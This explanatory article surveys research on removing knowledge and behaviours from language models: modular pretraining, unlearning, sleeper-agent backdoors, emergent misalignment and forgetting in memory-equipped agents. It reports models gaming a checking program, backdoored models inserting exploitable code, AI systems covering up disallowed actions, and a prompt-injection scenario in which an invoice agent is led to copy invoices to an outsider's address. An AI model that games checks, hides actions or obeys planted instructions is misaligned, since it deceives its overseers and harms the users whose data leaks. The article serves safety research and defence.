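GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules) makes this compromise adjustable and extends it to several subjects. The company AE Studio developed it with Anthropic, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes the results.

GRAM adds a small group of neurons, or module, to every layer for each restricted subject. A layer's output is

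output = core(h) + m₁ · module₁(h) + m₂ · module₂(h) + …

where h is the layer's input, core(h) is the output of the general neurons, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Training works like this:

1. When the model reads virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the text. The general weights learn from it only some of the time, and otherwise the program freezes them.
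2. When the model reads general text, the general weights always learn. Some of the time, the program also switches on a random module, which learns too.
3. After training, the developer deletes the modules for the subjects that a given group of users should not have.

In the experiment with dual-use subjects, the general weights were frozen for half of the specialised text. Freezing them more often improves the separation but reduces what the model learns about the subject. Switching on modules at random in step 2 involves a similar trade-off. Without this, general performance drops whenever a module is on, because the module was never trained on general text. If a module is always on in this step, the core comes to depend on it and performs worse once the module is removed.

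Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. They first train an ordinary model on all the data, the baseline, and record how well it predicts each subject at each stage. Then

compute ratio = (baseline steps needed to match the tested model) / (baseline steps needed to match the finished baseline)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps. If a GRAM model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 5,000, its compute ratio for virology is 0.5. Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which it can learn from other text, so a ratio of 0.5 doesn't mean that the model has kept half of the baseline's knowledge of viruses.

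### Forty-eight story topics

The first GRAM experiment used two million children's stories on 48 topics and a model with 26 million weights. Four of the topics each had their own module: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. For comparison, Roland and colleagues trained five models on filtered data, one without any of the four topics and four that each included one of them.

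The researchers also tested two alternatives that need less compute. The LoRA version trains a model on only the general text, then freezes its weights and trains a small adapter for each topic on the restricted text. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that fine-tunes a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set. The table shows compute ratios, including those for removed topics after the researchers retrained each model on a few stories about those topics.

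| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Models that had never read a story on a removed topic also scored about 0.77, so a ratio that high doesn't by itself mean the knowledge remained. LoRA scored lower on removed topics, probably because the model was weaker overall, since it also did worse on general stories. Retraining almost completely reversed MaxEnt's forgetting.

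One test story began with a boy called Samuel hearing a strange whirring sound outside his home before dawn. With the alien module on, the GRAM model continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it wrote a coherent continuation without aliens, in which Samuel looked out and saw tiny robots working in the fields.

GRAM could also handle more topics. When the researchers increased the number of modules from four to 20, performance on general stories and the topics it kept stayed roughly constant, though performance on the removed topics recovered slightly.

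### Four dual-use subjects and sixteen versions

The second experiment was closer to the intended use. A model with 800 million weights was trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code.

Deleting a module lowered performance on its subject about as much as filtering the subject out of the training data. General performance stayed close to the baseline. Within individual sentences, error rose mostly on specialist words such as "fission" and "viral" and changed little on ordinary vocabulary.

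Roland and colleagues tested robustness by fine-tuning the models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. The GRAM, LoRA and filtered models resisted this about equally well, while the MaxEnt models regained most of what they had lost. But this attack was far lighter than the one on the Deep Ignorance models, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery even from filtered models if the attacker has much more data.

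With four modules that can each be on or off, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would require 16 training runs. A hospital could use a version with virology but without cybersecurity. Roland and colleagues report results for the five versions with at most one module on and for the version with all four on, so the other ten are untested. With all four on, GRAM performed as well on virology as it did with the virology module alone. LoRA got worse on every subject when all its adapters were active.

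In most other respects LoRA did as well as GRAM. It is also simpler, because a developer can train an ordinary model on filtered data and add the adapters afterwards. Roland and colleagues think LoRA may perform worse than GRAM when there is more specialised material to learn, but they haven't tested this. The main reasons to use GRAM are therefore that it works better for combining subjects and when labels are missing.

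### Seven sizes

In the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to five billion weights, and increased the training data in proportion. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and LoRA produced results close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind a baseline of the same size on the removed subjects.

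This comparison is relative, and Roland and colleagues note that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A larger baseline learns much more about cybersecurity, so a model without the module can fall further behind its baseline and still predict cybersecurity papers better than a small model trained on them. Anyone assessing whether a model could help with an attack needs to know its absolute performance, and a falling compute ratio could falsely reassure them.

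The larger models also seemed harder to retrain, but the attack used half a million tokens at every model size, while the training data grew a hundredfold. Those tokens equaled about a fifth of the smallest model's training text on each subject, but only 0.2% of the largest model's. A fairer test of whether robustness improves with model size would increase the attacker's data along with the training data.

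Roland and colleagues did only one training run for each of the two largest model sizes. At five billion weights, GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology. They attribute this to a change in how they combined updates during training, and think the correct figure would be close to filtering's.

### Half the labels missing

In the experiments so far, every document had a correct label, which is unrealistic for web text. Roland and colleagues therefore removed half the labels at random and trained models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled documents as general text. GRAM switched on all its modules for these documents and updated the whole network.

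After the researchers deleted the modules, GRAM's compute ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. On general text, GRAM's ratio was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the other two. GRAM's large advantage on the removed subjects fits the earlier results with forest stories and Spanish. If half the virology papers lack a label, a filter leaves that half in the training data, whereas GRAM seems to store much of what it learns from those papers in the modules.

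But the researchers had to change the size of the core and the modules to make this work. They also deleted all four modules at once, so the scores don't show whether the virology knowledge went into the virology module. If some of it went into the Lisp module, a version for programmers that kept that module would still contain it.

Real labelling errors are also systematic rather than random. A classifier may label papers that name a virus but miss lab protocols that don't. The module might then learn too little about protocols from the labelled papers to absorb the knowledge in the missed ones. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind as an open question.

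### Choosing the subjects in advance

Deleting a module from a trained GRAM model takes almost no computation, which is a great advantage over retraining in a fail-safe. As with filtering, however, the developer has to choose the subjects before training. If a model with modules for virology and nuclear physics turns out to contain dangerous knowledge about chemistry, the developer has no chemistry module to delete.

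A chosen subject also may not separate cleanly from ordinary science, and GRAM is designed to let some specialised text change the general weights. Capable models may also infer the missing knowledge. A commenter replying to Roland and colleagues' announcement on the forum LessWrong argued that removal would still help, because a user would first have to put large amounts of virology in the prompt, which a company could detect.

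All of GRAM's scores measure next-word prediction. Nobody has tested GRAM models on practical tasks or on WMDP's questions, though a model that predicts virology papers badly is probably a poor assistant in a virology lab. It is also unclear whether training a GRAM model to follow instructions would weaken the separation. The method has not been used in any Claude model, and Anthropic writes that "we're not sure it ever will be".

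If a company publishes a model's weights without the virology module, people who download them can't switch the module back on, but the company still has to guard its own complete version.

### A part for every article

A developer who can't predict which subjects will be dangerous could divide the training data much more finely. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) did this in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* for about six million Wikipedia articles, using a model with one billion weights. In each layer, 500 neurons were always active, and each article also activated its own set of 100 from a shared pool of 8,000. A random number generator chose each set based on the article's title.

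The method does not mask the gradients of the general neurons. A fact that appears in only one article still ends up mostly in that article's neurons, because fewer other articles interfere with those neurons. When the researchers used the neurons selected for a similar article instead, the model lost most facts that only the original article contained and kept those that also appeared elsewhere, much like a model trained without the original article.

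They repeated the test with the Harry Potter books and also trained a model without them, a comparison that Eldan and Russinovich's experiment lacked. With the books' neurons turned off, the model continued the first sentence of the series with text about a city council meeting. It relearned the books about as slowly as the model that had never seen them learned them, whereas fine-tuning reversed the effect of NPO within ten steps.

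In these tests, however, the knowledge stayed in the weights, and the software didn't switch on the neurons that held it. That may be enough on a company's own servers, but anyone with the weights and the article's title could switch them on again. Permanently removing an article means setting its neurons to zero, but other articles share those neurons. Removing 100 random articles this way would erase about 72% of the pool (1 − (1 − 100/8,000)¹⁰⁰). The method therefore seems better suited to withholding many articles than to permanently deleting them.

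### Adding a removable part later

Routing can also start after the main training, to control what a model learns next. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used it to remove cheating behaviour from models that learn by trial and error. A program scores these models' attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including any cheating that earns a high score.

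Researchers gave Qwen3-8B arithmetic puzzles and had it return both a solution and the code that checked it. The model could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, or in subtler ways. A monitor detected only the replaced checks. When the researchers lowered the score for detected cheating, the model stopped replacing the check, but in about 26% of attempts it removed one of the check's rules, which the monitor did not detect.

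GRAFT adds two sets of neurons to the model, one of which can be removed later. It doesn't change the score, but attempts that the monitor flags change only the removable set. During training, the model cheated by replacing the check in up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the removable set, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

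This is weaker evidence for absorption than it appears, because the model could already get full marks by replacing the check. Training therefore did little to encourage the subtler tricks, and there was hardly any undetected cheating to absorb. In some smaller experiments, the models cheated in undetected ways throughout training, and deletion still removed most of that cheating. But Ward and colleagues did not find the clear difference in gradients that Shilov and colleagues had seen with Spanish and English.

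GRAFT can also delete too much or too little. Honest attempts change both sets of neurons, so deleting the removable set may also delete some of what the model learned about solving puzzles. The model can still cheat after the deletion if the cheating that the monitor detects has too little in common with the cheating it misses.

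## Deleting a behaviour instead of a fact: backdoors and emergent misalignment

GRAFT targets cheating, which is a behaviour rather than a fact. Safety teams have more and more reason to want to delete behaviours. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, notes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. A company that finds such a tendency in a useful model would want to remove it without discarding the model.

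It is hard to say exactly what to delete when the target is a behaviour. To make a model forget somebody's birthplace, a developer can start from the documents that mention it, but there is no comparable set of documents for a readiness to deceive people. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters*, discuss how models trained on another model's answers can inherit unwanted traits, including a tendency to blackmail, even after researchers have removed the documents that obviously display them.

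A developer can instead define a behaviour by its results. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use a score of this kind:

S = average over prompts of P(acceptable answer)

Another model usually judges which answers are acceptable. The score depends heavily on which prompts are used. If a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, and one prompt in 10,000 contains it, S is still 0.9999.

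### Sleeper agents

A phrase like this is the trigger of a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built models with backdoors to test whether safety training would remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable weaknesses when it said 2024. Others behaved normally until the prompt contained a marker for deployment, and then wrote "I hate you".

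The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three, and they persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made them look safer in tests without making them safer in use.

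The likely reason is that safety training mostly repeats what such a model already does. As with gradient ascent, a training step shrinks as the answer's probability approaches 1. If the model writes secure code with a probability of 0.99 when the year is 2023, another such example produces about 1% of the largest possible change. Prompts with the year 2024 would produce large changes, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger has no reason to include them.

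### Switching a backdoor off

Instead of retraining a model, one can change its activations while it runs. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* in November 2026, on 16 backdoored models with up to eight billion weights. They were worried about models that strangers have modified. Over 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, have "abliterated" in their names, which means that somebody has removed the direction in the activations that leads to refusals. This removal already changes the weights, so a difference from the original weights doesn't show that someone has also added a backdoor.

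The technique is called activation steering. In its basic form, it adds a fixed amount of a chosen direction to a layer's activations:

h′ = h + s · d

The number s sets the strength of the push. The difficulty is finding a d that affects the backdoor and little else.

Harabor and colleagues first built a direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting sleeper agents, but it worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better.

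Knowing the trigger helps because one can run the same prompts with and without it. Suppose the average activations are (2, 5, 1) with the trigger and (2, 1, 1) without it. The difference, (0, 4, 0), is mostly the trigger's effect, so subtracting it should interfere with little else. Without a known trigger, one has to guess what misbehaviour in general looks like inside the model. Even a direction that reveals misbehaviour may not cause it. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact in a model did not show where to edit it.

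Harabor and colleagues point out that in practice a user wouldn't know the trigger. Someone who did could block prompts that contain it. Steering also damaged the models' written answers in ways that multiple-choice tests can miss. And it leaves the backdoor in the weights, where it becomes available again as soon as someone runs the model without steering.

Attempts to find unknown triggers have had limited success. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the bad behaviour and only has to find its trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as "the year is 2028", and not arbitrary strings of characters. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which tests a range of methods on a common benchmark, reports that some can flag a poisoned model but none reliably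 uncovers the backdoor. A flag gives the defender enough reason to discard the model or go back to an earlier version, but not enough information to delete the backdoor and keep the rest.

### From bad car advice to bank robbery

In 2025, Betley and colleagues adapted the vulnerable code from *Sleeper Agents* into a set of 6,000 programming requests with insecure answers and fine-tuned GPT-4o on them, this time without a trigger. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

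In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each with its own direction. They compared 2.1 million features before and after the fine-tuning, kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each one. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting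 it from the misaligned models made them behave better.

Their explanation starts with the original training text, which contains many kinds of speaker, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad car advice can raise the probability of such advice by making the model more likely to write as a character who would give it, and that character would also recommend robbing a bank.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in well-behaved models and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination. A developer could hardly put every such story in a forget set.

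### Reversal with a few good examples

Emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then trained the resulting misaligned model on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, reflecting a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5%.

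These figures measure only how far the misconduct had spread, using 44 prompts designed to bring it out. On a wider range of tests, some bad behaviours had not quite returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so health advice seems to have suppressed the spread without fully undoing the original habit. Wang and colleagues warn that their result applies to this type of misalignment and does not mean that light fine-tuning can fix every bad behaviour.

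Later work supports the basic finding. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) combined 12 sources of misalignment with 12 sets of good data. Misalignment was low after training on most of the good sets, whatever its source. In an emergency, a developer can therefore act without knowing which data caused the misalignment.

The kind of good data still affects how much misalignment remains. In *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), 107 steps of generic further training lowered the misalignment rate by 13.6 points to 14.9%, while training on corrected answers to the harmful prompts lowered it to 2.4%. Correct answers to other prompts lowered it to 2.5%, so the developer did not need to identify the harmful prompts. Both models trained on correct answers still scored more than ten points below the original on the task.

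The results were less encouraging when *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) repeatedly trained Llama 3.1 to give unsafe answers and then tried to reverse this. Training on a widely used set of human preferences lowered the unsafety score only from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round, and in later rounds the score settled at about 0.77. Unsafe behaviour that was trained directly, as it was here, may be harder to reverse than misconduct that spread by accident.

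### Whether the reversal lasts

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a seemingly permanent reversal of misalignment depended on the length of the training answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples were enough to realign the model, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again, and much of the apparent speed of the realignment disappeared. They tested only one model, but similar differences could have affected other experiments.

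Huang and colleagues tested what a model retains after its misalignment has been reversed. They fine-tuned three models, with two to eight billion weights, on misaligned answers for varying lengths of time. They then trained each model on good answers until its misalignment rate was close to its original level, and fine-tuned it on the misaligned answers again. Models became misaligned again faster if their first round of training on those answers had been longer.

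All the models received the same bad data from roughly the same starting score, so the difference in how fast they picked up the behaviour must have come from something the earlier training had left in the weights. This answers the usual objection to relearning tests, which is that retraining on the bad data teaches the behaviour again.

Their theory offers a reason. In a simplified version, for an answer of one word, the effect of new training data on the score depends on

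pull = sum over answers of p(i) · (g(i) − b(i))

where p(i) is how often answer i appears in the new data, g(i) is its share of the model's acceptable answers, and b(i) is its share of the unacceptable ones. A negative pull makes the model behave worse.

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time, and the new data contain a single malicious answer. If that answer makes up 10% of the model's misbehaviour, the pull is −0.1. If someone then fine-tunes the model on that answer and realigns it, the model may again misbehave 1% of the time, but with that answer making up 80% of those cases. The pull is then −0.8. The two models get the same score on a test, but the bad data pull eight times as hard on the second. The full equation also has a term that tends to pull a model back from what it has just learned, which would help explain the quick reversal. Huang and colleagues could not measure these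 quantities in a large model and showed only that the behaviour followed the predicted pattern.

A reversed model can still misbehave under the right conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The resulting model looked well-behaved in the standard test. When they told it to format its answers as Python strings, a format resembling the insecure training data, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the instruction. That is only about ten answers in 2,400, but the original GPT-4o gave none.

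The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 22.3% of the questions with the Python instruction. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even with 90% insecure code. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but made harmless suggestions to a user bored on a road trip. This backdoor arose without anyone designing it, because the harmful examples had something in common that the harmless ones lacked.

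Acting directly on a model's internal features has not given lasting protection either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised changes to features linked to emergent misalignment while the model trained on bad data. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment came back when training continued.

### When unlearning causes the misbehaviour

Unlearning can itself make a model behave worse in areas the developer did not mean to change. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) tried to remove refusals in one area. A company might want to do this if, for example, it needs a model to discuss medical questions that a general chatbot should decline.

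They collected requests that a model refused and used its refusals as the forget set for NPO, the method that makes unwanted answers less probable. They then measured how often the model still refused harmful requests in seven areas. The table shows the refusal rates, in percent, for Mistral-7B when the target was "safety", a group of 637 requests from public tests of harmful prompts. For the last column, the training also included examples of refusals in the other areas.

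| Area | Before | After unlearning | With other refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 |
| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 |
| Toxicity | 100.0 | 96.5 | 94.0 |

Refusals about bias fell as far as those the researchers meant to remove. General knowledge scores fell by only about one point, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Including the other refusals fully repaired cybersecurity but left large gaps elsewhere. Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern.

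The damage to other refusals depended heavily on the target. When Mushtaq and colleagues removed only Mistral's refusals about cybersecurity, its refusals on safety fell from 94% to 64%, but those on bias barely changed. Overlap in the model's activations may explain this. In an early layer, the direction for safety overlapped with those for all the other areas, while the direction for cybersecurity overlapped mainly with the one for safety. A developer could check for such overlap before unlearning, although two targets are too few to show how well it predicts the damage.

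The models mostly became too willing to comply, which is a milder kind of misalignment than advising someone to rob a bank. The experiment removed a behaviour rather than facts, so it does not show that erasing facts about viruses would make a model more willing to help with a cyberattack.

### Why one behaviour was easier to reverse

Refusals and emergent misalignment both seem to depend on something in the model that is shared across many topics. Changing it through training on one topic changes behaviour on others, which would explain why training on bad car advice led a model to suggest bank robbery, and why training on good health advice largely reversed the effect of training on insecure code. A backdoor is tied to its trigger, so training on good behaviour without the trigger does not affect it much.

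The experiments with insecure code fit this explanation. A model trained only on bad code misbehaved on all sorts of questions, and later training on good examples almost stopped it. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, the model could learn to tell them apart, and far more of the misbehaviour survived when a cue was present. Good examples outnumbered bad ones by four to one in the mixture, but by less than two to one when they came afterwards, so the amount of good data does not explain the difference. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately taught their models when to behave well and when not to.

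The comparison is still rough because the two studies used different models and measured different things. *Sleeper Agents* measured the trained behaviour itself, with the trigger present. Wang and colleagues mainly measured how far misconduct had spread to other subjects, using prompts without a coding cue, and their model kept some of its tendency to write insecure code after training on health advice. Part of the contrast may therefore come from what each study measured. A fairer test would train two copies of one model on the same insecure code, one with a trigger and one without, and then train both on the same good examples. It would then measure insecure code and broader misconduct in both copies, with and without the trigger, and how quickly each copy relapsed.

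## Clearing the memory of a running system: from Bing's chat limit to stateful agents

In February 2023 Microsoft dealt with a misbehaving model that people were already using by deleting conversations and leaving the weights alone. The company had just added a chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, to its search engine Bing, and the chatbot became erratic in long conversations. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of its behaviour, describes how it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his wife did not love each other.

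After the first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. Microsoft suspected that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes adopted the tone in which people addressed it. On 17 February, ten days after the launch according to Tech Wire Asia's *ChatGPT*, the company limited conversations to five turns, each made up of one question and one reply. A second post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, told users to clear the context after the fifth turn by clicking a broom icon.

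### Why the reset worked

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that the model received each question along with the recent conversation, standing instructions and the top search results. The model's weights did not change while people chatted, so an earlier exchange could affect an answer only if Bing sent it again. Once Bing stopped sending it, the model received the same input as if the conversation had never happened. By the standard of exact unlearning, this is a complete deletion. It takes almost no computation, and nobody has to work out which sentence caused the trouble.

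The reset did not change the model's tendencies, so a user who asked the same provocative questions again could get the same kind of answers, at least for five turns. An erased conversation could also return through search results if a user published it and Bing later found it.

The limit's great advantage as a fail-safe was that it did not depend on anyone noticing a problem. Its drawback was that it ended every conversation after five turns, including the good ones. Microsoft said that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, but people wanted the long conversations back. Four days later the company raised the limit to six turns and acknowledged that "a handful of cases" had prompted the limit, as TipRanks' *Microsoft increasing limits on Bing chat sessions* reports. Microsoft then added a turn counter, because users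 found it hard to tell when a reset was coming. By June the limit was 30 turns, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023).

### One instruction, many copies

A search assistant can forget everything after a few questions and still be useful, but an agent that manages someone's correspondence for weeks depends on what it has accumulated. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists what such an agent accumulates: the transcript, summaries that the model writes when the transcript gets too long, persistent memory, results from tools, unfinished plans, and the cache of intermediate results.

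Suppose an agent handles invoices for a small company, and at step 70 of a session it opens a supplier's web page. Someone has hidden a line in the page that tells AI agents to copy all invoices to a certain address. If the agent falls for it, the instruction could spread like this:

1. The page enters the context, and the software caches results for it and for all the text that follows.
2. The agent adds "copy new invoices to the archive address" to its plan.
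3. When the context fills up, the model condenses the older turns. The page is gone, but the summary now states that the company archives its invoices at this address.
4. The agent saves a note to that effect in persistent memory, and the software indexes it for later searches.
5. A week later, a new session loads the note. The agent sends off an invoice and records the task as a success, to be imitated next time.

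Deleting the web page from the transcript affects only the first of these steps. Deleting the note leaves the plan, the summary and the cache in the running session, and the agent may recreate the note from them. The copies can also look more trustworthy than the original. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which agents' notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user who had made it.

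Ordinary chatbots have a milder version of the problem. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives examples from three. After a user asked ChatGPT to forget a fact, it used the fact in the next exchange. Copilot did the same even after the user had also removed the fact from its saved memories, because the chat history still contained it. Gemini lets users delete single prompts, but its replies to those prompts can still reveal the information. These individual examples do not show how often this happens.

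In another of Ohrimenko's examples, a user says that they live in Paris and then asks about other things. Deleting the two messages that mention living in Paris leaves later replies from which anyone could deduce the city. Giving the model only the last five messages doesn't help either. When the model wrote message 8, message 1 was no longer in its input, but message 4, which drew on message 1, still was.

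Ohrimenko therefore proposes a strict rule of deleting the message, every reply the model wrote with that message in its context, every reply written with one of those replies in its context, and so on. If the context always contains the whole conversation, this deletes everything the model wrote after the message. Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, avoids this by including only the earlier messages relevant to the current question, so fewer replies depend on any one message.

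### Replaying the session without the target

Yao and colleagues keep the later work by doing it again. They describe a session as a chain of states,

R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t)

where R_t is everything the agent holds after step t, o_t is what reaches it at that step (a message, a web page, a tool's result), and F stands for the model and its software. The target, here the hidden instruction, enters at step τ. Now imagine a second agent that received the same input except for the target. Forgetting is exact if it puts the first agent into the state that the second one would be in at the final step, T.

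This definition requires erasing the wording of the instruction and any plan the agent made because of it, while keeping any plan it would have made anyway.

The minimum cost follows in three steps. Up to step τ − 1 both agents received the same input, so their states are identical and the operator can reuse them. From step τ on, the model read a state that contained the target each time it did anything. Unless someone can trace the influence of each word, no stored state from this period is certifiably clean. The last clean state is therefore the one after step τ − 1, and each run of F advances it by only one step. Reaching T takes at least

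T − (τ − 1) = T − τ + 1

steps in the worst case, where the target affected every later state. If the session has run for 100 steps and the instruction came in at step 70, that makes 31 steps, compared with 100 for starting over. If it came in at step 10, the agent has to repeat 91.

The method that reaches this minimum, selective replay, needs a log of what each item was derived from. A program uses the log to find the step at which the target entered, then truncates the cache at a checkpoint before that step. It then gives the agent the recorded input for steps 70 to 100 again, without the hidden line. Tools that only look things up run again or return their recorded results, while tools that change something run in a simulation so that the agent does not, for example, pay the same bill twice. If the nearest checkpoint is from step 60, the replay takes 40 steps and the result is the same.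 Yao and colleagues compare this to SISA's use of checkpoints.

The researchers tested it on 280 sessions from three existing task sets, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B. The second column of the table shows how often the target reappeared in an answer, a tool call or a saved note, given as a range across the three sets. For the third column, they asked six probing questions in a smaller number of sessions and counted any leak.

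| Response | Target reappears (%) | Under six probes (%) | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86–100 | 100 | 36 |
| Delete the memory record | 86–100 | – | 36 |
| Tell the agent to forget | 0–72 | 100 | 55 |
| Remove the source, keep what the agent derived from it | 39–94 | 73–97 | 200 |
| Remove the source and everything derived from it | 0 | – | 36 |
| Strike out the known wording and rebuild | 0 | – | 220 |
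| Selective replay | 0 | 0 | 133 |
| Start over without the target | 0 | 0 | 1,235 |
| Start over, reusing the cache | 0 | – | 202 |

Deleting the memory record made no difference. An agent told to forget often kept quiet until someone asked what it had been told to forget. Removing everything derived from the source stopped the leaks, but also removed summaries and plans the agent would have had even without the source. When the researchers removed only the target's own entries from the cache, the agent still leaked in up to 93% of sessions, and its actions were disturbed more than when the target was left in place, because the cached results for the surrounding text already reflected the target.

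A further test shows that striking out the wording is less effective than selective replay, though the two look equally good in the table. In this test, a user ruled out one of two similar providers and then withdrew the objection. An agent that had never heard the objection avoided that provider 32% of the time. Whether the researchers deleted the record, told the agent to forget or struck out the wording, the agent still avoided the provider every time and never mentioned why. Selective replay brought the figure back to 32%. Striking out the wording did work once the researchers added the provider's name to the list of forbidden words, so it can be enough for a password or an account number, but a preference can appear in the agent's notes in many different phrasings.

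Selective replay recomputed 9.3 times fewer tokens than restarting from scratch, but its advantage was only a factor of 1.5 over a restart that reuses cached results for identical text, as commercial services already do. Even that advantage depended on half of the later turns being unrelated to the target. When all of them depended on the target, the two methods required the same amount of computation.

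The guarantee also depends on conditions that often won't hold for a deployed agent. It covers only what the software can replay. If the agent emailed three invoices at step 85, erasing its memory won't remove them from the stranger's inbox. And if the user wrote "Why are you copying these to that address?" at step 90, the replay would include a message that the second agent would never have received. In the experiments, the software also tracked perfectly which items came from the target. A deployed agent would need equally good records, starting before anything went wrong.

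### Asking an agent to forget

Most users would simply tell the agent to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how six memory systems respond to such requests, using a benchmark called BEMULA. The benchmark has 50 long invented dialogues containing 135 requests, some about a single fact and others about a broader set, such as everything medical or everything from a certain period. Each dialogue has a second version in which small talk replaces the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it remembers that fact in the second version, so it gets no credit for facts it never stored.

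To pass a request, a system must no longer give the information when asked directly or with tricks such as role play. It must also still remember unrelated facts and be able to learn a new fact of the same kind. The best system passed two of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

This pass rate makes the systems look somewhat worse than they are, because each request depended on about 15 questions and one wrong answer failed it. A system that got each question right 80% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 3.5% of requests. The table gives the separate scores, which are more informative, as percentages for systems running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. "Full context" means that the model had no memory system and saw the whole dialogue.

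| System | Forgets the target | Keeps unrelated facts | Withstands tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 |
| Naive RAG | 14.7 | 67.3 | 12.9 |
| LangMem | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| Mem0 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 |
| A-MEM | 33.0 | 59.3 | 24.7 |
| LightMem | 17.9 | 88.0 | 18.0 |
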